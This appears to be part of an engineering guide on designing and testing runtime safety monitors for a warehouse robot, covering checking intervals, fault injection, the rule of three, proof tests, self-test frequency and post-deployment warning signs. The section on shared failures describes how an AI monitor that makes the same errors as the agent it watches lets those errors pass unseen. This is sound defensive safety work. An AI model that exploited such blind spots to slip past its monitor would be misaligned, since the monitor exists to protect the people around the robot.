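Gradual harm is also hard to detect if it begins before anyone has recorded normal behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models' performance in long conversations declined from the first turn, even in the conversations meant to show normal behaviour. In one experiment, the change detectors found at most 6.7% of the changes at any setting. If the example robot's gripper was crooked when it arrived, a monitor that learned from the robot's first thousand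 placements would treat the lean as normal. An engineer should set the zero point with a level or a stack built by hand.

Other harms leave no sign the robot's sensors can detect. Small knocks may gradually crack the glass jars inside a box, and a camera in front of a stack may not show that the stack is leaning towards it. At three of Kang and Seo's sites, the share of hazards detected levelled off at about 60%, and allowing more false alarms didn't raise it. They suggest that their training data covered too few kinds of hazard, and note that the robot's low camera couldn't see a ditch behind a crest.

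For such hazards, the designer can limit the number of steps instead of relying on a monitor to notice the harm. If the robot never stacks more than ten of the 15 cm boxes, a stack with a steady lean of less than 15 mm per box will stay up even if the camera fails. Shorter stacks take up more floor space. For the jars, staff could limit how many times the robot moves a box before somebody opens it and looks inside.

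## Putting the schedule together and testing it

The example robot needs several safeguards, including a cap on the height of stacks. The table combines them for an aisle where people come into view 2.0 m away and may walk towards the robot.

| Hazard | Time available | Monitor | Interval or other safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks into the path | 0.37 s from first sight to the point of no return | Proximity sensor | A check every 0.1 s, with a watchdog timer that brakes if a verdict is late | The longest safe interval is 0.27 s |
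| The arm swings a load across the aisle | 0.4 s to apply the arm's brakes | Peak recorder, read once a minute | A limit on speed and force | The recorder reveals the fault only after the swing |
| A damaged battery heats up | 10 minutes on average, 2 minutes at worst | Vision-language model with thermal images | A check about every 9 s | This costs least, and safety alone would allow 77 s |
| A stack leans | 30 boxes | Camera that compares the newest box with the bottom one | A measurement after each placement, and at most ten boxes | No single placement looks wrong |
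| The arm cuts a cable instead of a strap | 0.2 s | Vision-language model, with a person for doubtful cases | A pre-execution check | Nobody can stop the blade in time |

The proximity sensor's interval is well below the limit because the sensor may miss somebody. With one check every 0.1 s, it checks at least twice in the first 0.2 s that a person is there. If only the second check detects them, the brakes still come on within 0.3 s. The second check doesn't help if something makes the sensor miss the person every time, such as dark clothing that absorbs its signal.

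The designer also has to check that monitors sharing equipment can keep to the schedule. If a battery check takes 3.1 s and covers one shelf, one model can check three shelves in about 9 s and 24 shelves in just over 74 s, which is still within the safety limit. But if the same model also has to approve a cut, the 24-shelf round takes longer than 77 s. The proximity sensor should therefore have its own processor, and the designer should limit how many shelves each model covers.

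### Staging hazards and faults

Engineers test such a schedule by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and recording how the system responds. For the example robot, they could pull a foam dummy into the aisle at 1.6 m/s, put a heating pad inside a battery case and build a stack with a known lean. They should also interfere with the monitors by freezing a camera image, delaying the network or smearing a lens.

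*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free toolkit that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). The toolkit inserts each fault for a run of consecutive frames and labels every faulty frame, so engineers know when the fault began and can measure how long a monitor takes to detect it. Engineers can easily reuse recordings, but they can't test the brakes with them, so they need to run the final tests on the real robot.

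The timing of a test affects whether it exposes a mistake. Suppose someone mistakenly sets the proximity sensor to check every 0.3 s. If the dummy appears at random moments, the brakes come on too late in only 12% of trials, and ten trials have a 29% chance of missing the mistake. A dummy that appears just after an observation exposes the mistake every time. Random timing is still necessary for estimating how often the monitor will be late in service, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses deliberate timing in simulation, injecting wrong commands when the car is near restricted zones and other places where it could soon become unable to recover.

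Engineers should measure the whole time from the first sign of the hazard to the safe state. A separate high-speed camera can do this by filming both the dummy and the wheels. The robot's own log leaves out the wait before the sensor detects the dummy. If a person appears at 2.0 m, the brakes must come on within 0.37 s and the robot must be at a standstill within 0.87 s.

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected four faults into a monitor for robots that work near people. The monitor consists of two small computers, each of which looks for people and supervises the other.

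| Fault | Time to detect it |
|---|---|
| The AI processor hangs | 2 ms |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms |
| One computer stops sending its regular signal | 52 ms |
| A sensor fails | 2,010 ms |

The sensor fault took longest because the program waits two seconds to avoid reacting to brief noise. The other computer can protect people in the meantime, but a robot with only one sensor would drive 2 m blind at 1.0 m/s. After a power or signal fault, the affected computer needed about 40 s to restart, and during that time a fault in the other computer would leave people unprotected.

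### How many trials are enough

A test report should give the number of trials, late detections, missed detections and false stops, as well as the slowest response time. The average response time can hide failures. If the brakes come on after 0.2 s in 998 trials and after 1.5 s in two, the average is 0.203 s, even though the robot hit a test dummy twice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends counting unsafe successes, in which the robot completes its task but breaks a safety rule.

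A test with no late detections doesn't prove the rate of late detections is zero. If each trial has a probability p of a late detection, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so at 95% confidence the true rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons judging a new technique that has not yet harmed a patient. To show that fewer than 0.1% of detections are late, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a late one. If one is late, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

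Published tests of robot monitors are usually much smaller. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports no false triggers in 40 trials with a real robot packing reels, but its monitor missed 3 of the 18 failures that occurred (17%). At 95% confidence, the true false-trigger rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials, and the true miss rate could be as high as 38% of failures.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers stage 30 situations 100 times each, and the result depends only on the situation, they have 30 independent trials rather than 3,000, and the upper limit is 10%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises engineers to group generated test cases by cause, so that they don't mistake many versions of one problem for broad coverage.

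Even a proven rate of 0.1% may not be good enough. If people step in front of the robot 20 times a day, that rate allows one late detection every 50 days. Trials can therefore check the worst-case calculation but not replace it. The same is true of latency measurements. Over 10,000 cycles, Huang and colleagues' monitor averaged 35 ms in the simplest scene and took 58 ms at its slowest. By the rule of three, up to 3 cycles in 10,000 could be slower than that, or about 11 an hour at ten checks a second.

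### Late detection and failed responses

A test should also cover what happens after detection. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a self-driving car that moves at random between road situations, some of which require it to brake for a hazard. They based the transitions on recordings of human drivers. One of their studies assumed that the car initially overlooks one hazard in 10,000 and takes 0.8 to 2.9 s on average to detect an overlooked hazard, depending on the situation.

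Over 9,100 hours of driving, the chance of a serious accident was 1.8%. Making the response to detected hazards ten times as reliable reduced this only to 0.6%, because the study kept the accident rate during the delay the same. If the risks from the delay and from failed responses simply add up, about 0.5% would remain even with a perfect response.

Popov and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their studies as a whole that the length of the delay hardly matters compared with failures of the response. That conclusion is a poor reason to lengthen a checking interval, because they had no data on how often a delay leads to an accident and tried plausible rates instead of calculating them from speeds and distances. For the example robot, the geometry is known, and braking 0.1 s after the point of no return means a collision. Their result does support testing the brakes as thoroughly as the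 sensor.

### When the monitor has failed silently

A monitor that passes every test can still fail later in ways that the watchdog timer doesn't detect, such as a sensor sticking on "clear". Engineers find such hidden failures with proof tests, in which they create the condition that the equipment should respond to and see whether it does. To test the arm's speed limiter, for example, they could command the arm to move faster than the limit.

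The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard has already failed when somebody needs it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's safety regulator, gives the standard approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = λT/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures, and T is the time between proof tests rather than between checks. A failure can begin at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half of T on average. If a limiter has one hidden failure per 100,000 hours, the probability that it won't work when needed is 0.4% with monthly tests and 4.4% with yearly ones. If the robot's controller commanded a dangerous swing once every five years, the limiter would fail to stop one about every 1,400 years with monthly tests and about every 114 years with yearly ones.

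These figures assume that the test finds every hidden failure. In HSE's example, a valve has a 3.2% probability of failure on demand when engineers test it fully every four years. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this only to 1.5%, and even constant partial testing could not bring it below 1.4%, because whatever the partial test doesn't cover still goes four years without a test.

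Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula that accounts for failures the proof test never finds, which stay hidden until the equipment is replaced. Suppose monthly tests find 90% of the limiter's hidden failures and the limiter stays in use for ten years. The average probability that it fails when needed is then 4.7%, which is higher than it would be with complete tests once a year. A proof test of the battery monitor should therefore include several kinds of damaged battery, some partly hidden and some in poor light, as well as an easy target in the middle of the image.

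### Testing more often than hazards arise

HSE limits its formula to safeguards that are needed no more than once a year. People step in front of the robot far more often, so if its proximity sensor fails, the next person will probably arrive long before the next monthly test. Almost every hidden failure could lead to a collision. At one failure per 100,000 hours, a warehouse with 100 such robots would have a failure about every six weeks.

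The sensor therefore needs automatic self-tests that run much more often than hazards arise. If hazards arise at random, the same formula that gives the share of batteries that fail between checks also gives the chance that a hazard comes before the next self-test.

| Self-tests per hazard, on average | Failures followed by a hazard before the next self-test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 2% |
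| 100 | 0.5% |

Safety standards use a factor of 100. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020) explains the rule for machines with a single safety channel and calls the safety provided by infrequent tests "deceptive". The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 also allows a factor of 25 if engineers add 10% to the calculated failure rate. Alternatively, the test can run whenever protection is needed, provided the machine detects the fault and responds before the hazard can cause harm.

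If somebody steps in front of the robot once an hour, a factor of 100 requires a self-test every 36 seconds. If the robot shelves a damaged battery every 200 hours, the same factor requires a thermal camera self-test every two hours. The robot could also test the camera each time it shelves a battery, since even the fastest credible case leaves two minutes.

The general standard IEC 61508 gives self-tests full credit if they run 100 times as often as hazards arise, and none if they run less often. *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions*, from the certification company exida, calls the factor of 100 excessive. Goble, writing for exida, reports that self-tests run twice as often as hazards arise deserve 78% of the credit. This agrees with the table, where 21% of failures go undetected at that rate. Partial credit is reasonable if hazards arise at random. But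 in a warehouse, people may crowd the aisles at the start of a shift, so the designer should calculate the factor for the busiest hour.

Self-tests can also fail silently. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* calculates that when self-tests that normally catch 99% of dangerous failures stop working, a dangerous undetected failure can become up to 99 times as likely. Engineers should therefore occasionally inject a fault that the self-test ought to find.

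### Failures that the agent and its monitor share

A monitor also adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the robot's controller mistakes one cable in 100 for a strap, and the monitor approves one wrong cut in 20. If their errors are independent, the robot cuts one cable in 2,000. But if the monitor approves half of this controller's mistakes, the robot cuts one in 200. Engineers should therefore test the monitor on mistakes this controller actually makes.

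Even different kinds of sensor tend to fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on the same driving scenes. Within 10 m of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. The two detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

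AI models can share errors even more strongly. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted cases by risk were each wrong about 19–20% of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, 3.5 times as often as if their errors were independent. Even with a rule that erred on the side of caution, 90.6% of the remaining dangerous underestimates of risk came when the agents agreed. A person called in only when the two agents disagreed would not see those cases.

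*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying the monitor from another company therefore helps less than giving it different information. For example, a metal detector beside the blade could detect a cable that looks exactly like a strap.

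### Signs that an interval is wrong

Once the robot is in service, its records can show that a checking interval is no longer suitable. The most useful figure is the time left before the point of no return when each intervention began. For a person who appears at 2.0 m, at least 0.17 s should remain if the sensor detects them at the first observation, and at least 0.07 s if it needs a second. Smaller margins mean that the monitor has become slower or that people are appearing closer than the designer assumed.

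| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions begin close to the deadline | Longer latency or faster hazards | Measure both again and recalculate the interval |
| Near misses become more frequent | More people in the aisles, or later detection | Compare the number of near misses with the number of encounters |
| Staff dismiss alarms without looking | Too many false alarms | Improve the monitor before adding checks |
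| The watchdog stops the robot more often | An overloaded computer or network | Find the cause before changing the timer |
| Workers find hot batteries before the monitor does | A blind spot or too long an interval | See whether the monitor had an image of the battery |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds less obvious signs, such as repeated replanning, slower tasks and a worsening grip. A single bad month can be chance, since a robot that averages four near misses a month will have eight or more in about one month in 20 even if nothing has changed. A cumulative sum of the monthly counts, like the one for the leaning stack, can detect a lasting increase.

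The number of incidents also depends on how many hazards the robot meets. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that if hazards arise more often than the designer assumed, the risk can exceed the tolerable limit even if the safeguard works as designed. Operators should therefore count hazards as well as accidents.

### What should prompt a new calculation

Some changes require recalculating the safe interval without waiting for a warning sign. If the warehouse raises the robot's speed from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s, the longest safe interval for a person at 2.0 m falls from 0.27 to 0.14 s. A check every 0.1 s is still frequent enough, but if one check misses the person, the next may come too late.

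| Change | What to recalculate or test again |
|---|---|
| Faster robot, heavier load or worn brakes | Stopping distance and the interval for people |
| New task or tool | The list of hazards and irreversible acts |
| New type of battery | The shortest hazard onset time |
| Busier aisles | How often the sensor tests itself |
| New version of the monitor's model | Worst-case latency, missed detections and false stops |
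| New version of the controller | Its typical mistakes, and how many of them the monitor catches |

A new model version can be better on average and still miss something the old one detected, so the old version's 3,000 successful trials cannot support the same claim for the new one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when the robot's body, its physical authority or its core behaviour changes. If the change affects only how the robot detects people, the operator can limit the robot to 0.5 m/s until the tests are complete. At that speed, the longest safe interval is 0.63 s with the old latency, which leaves some room if the new version is slower.
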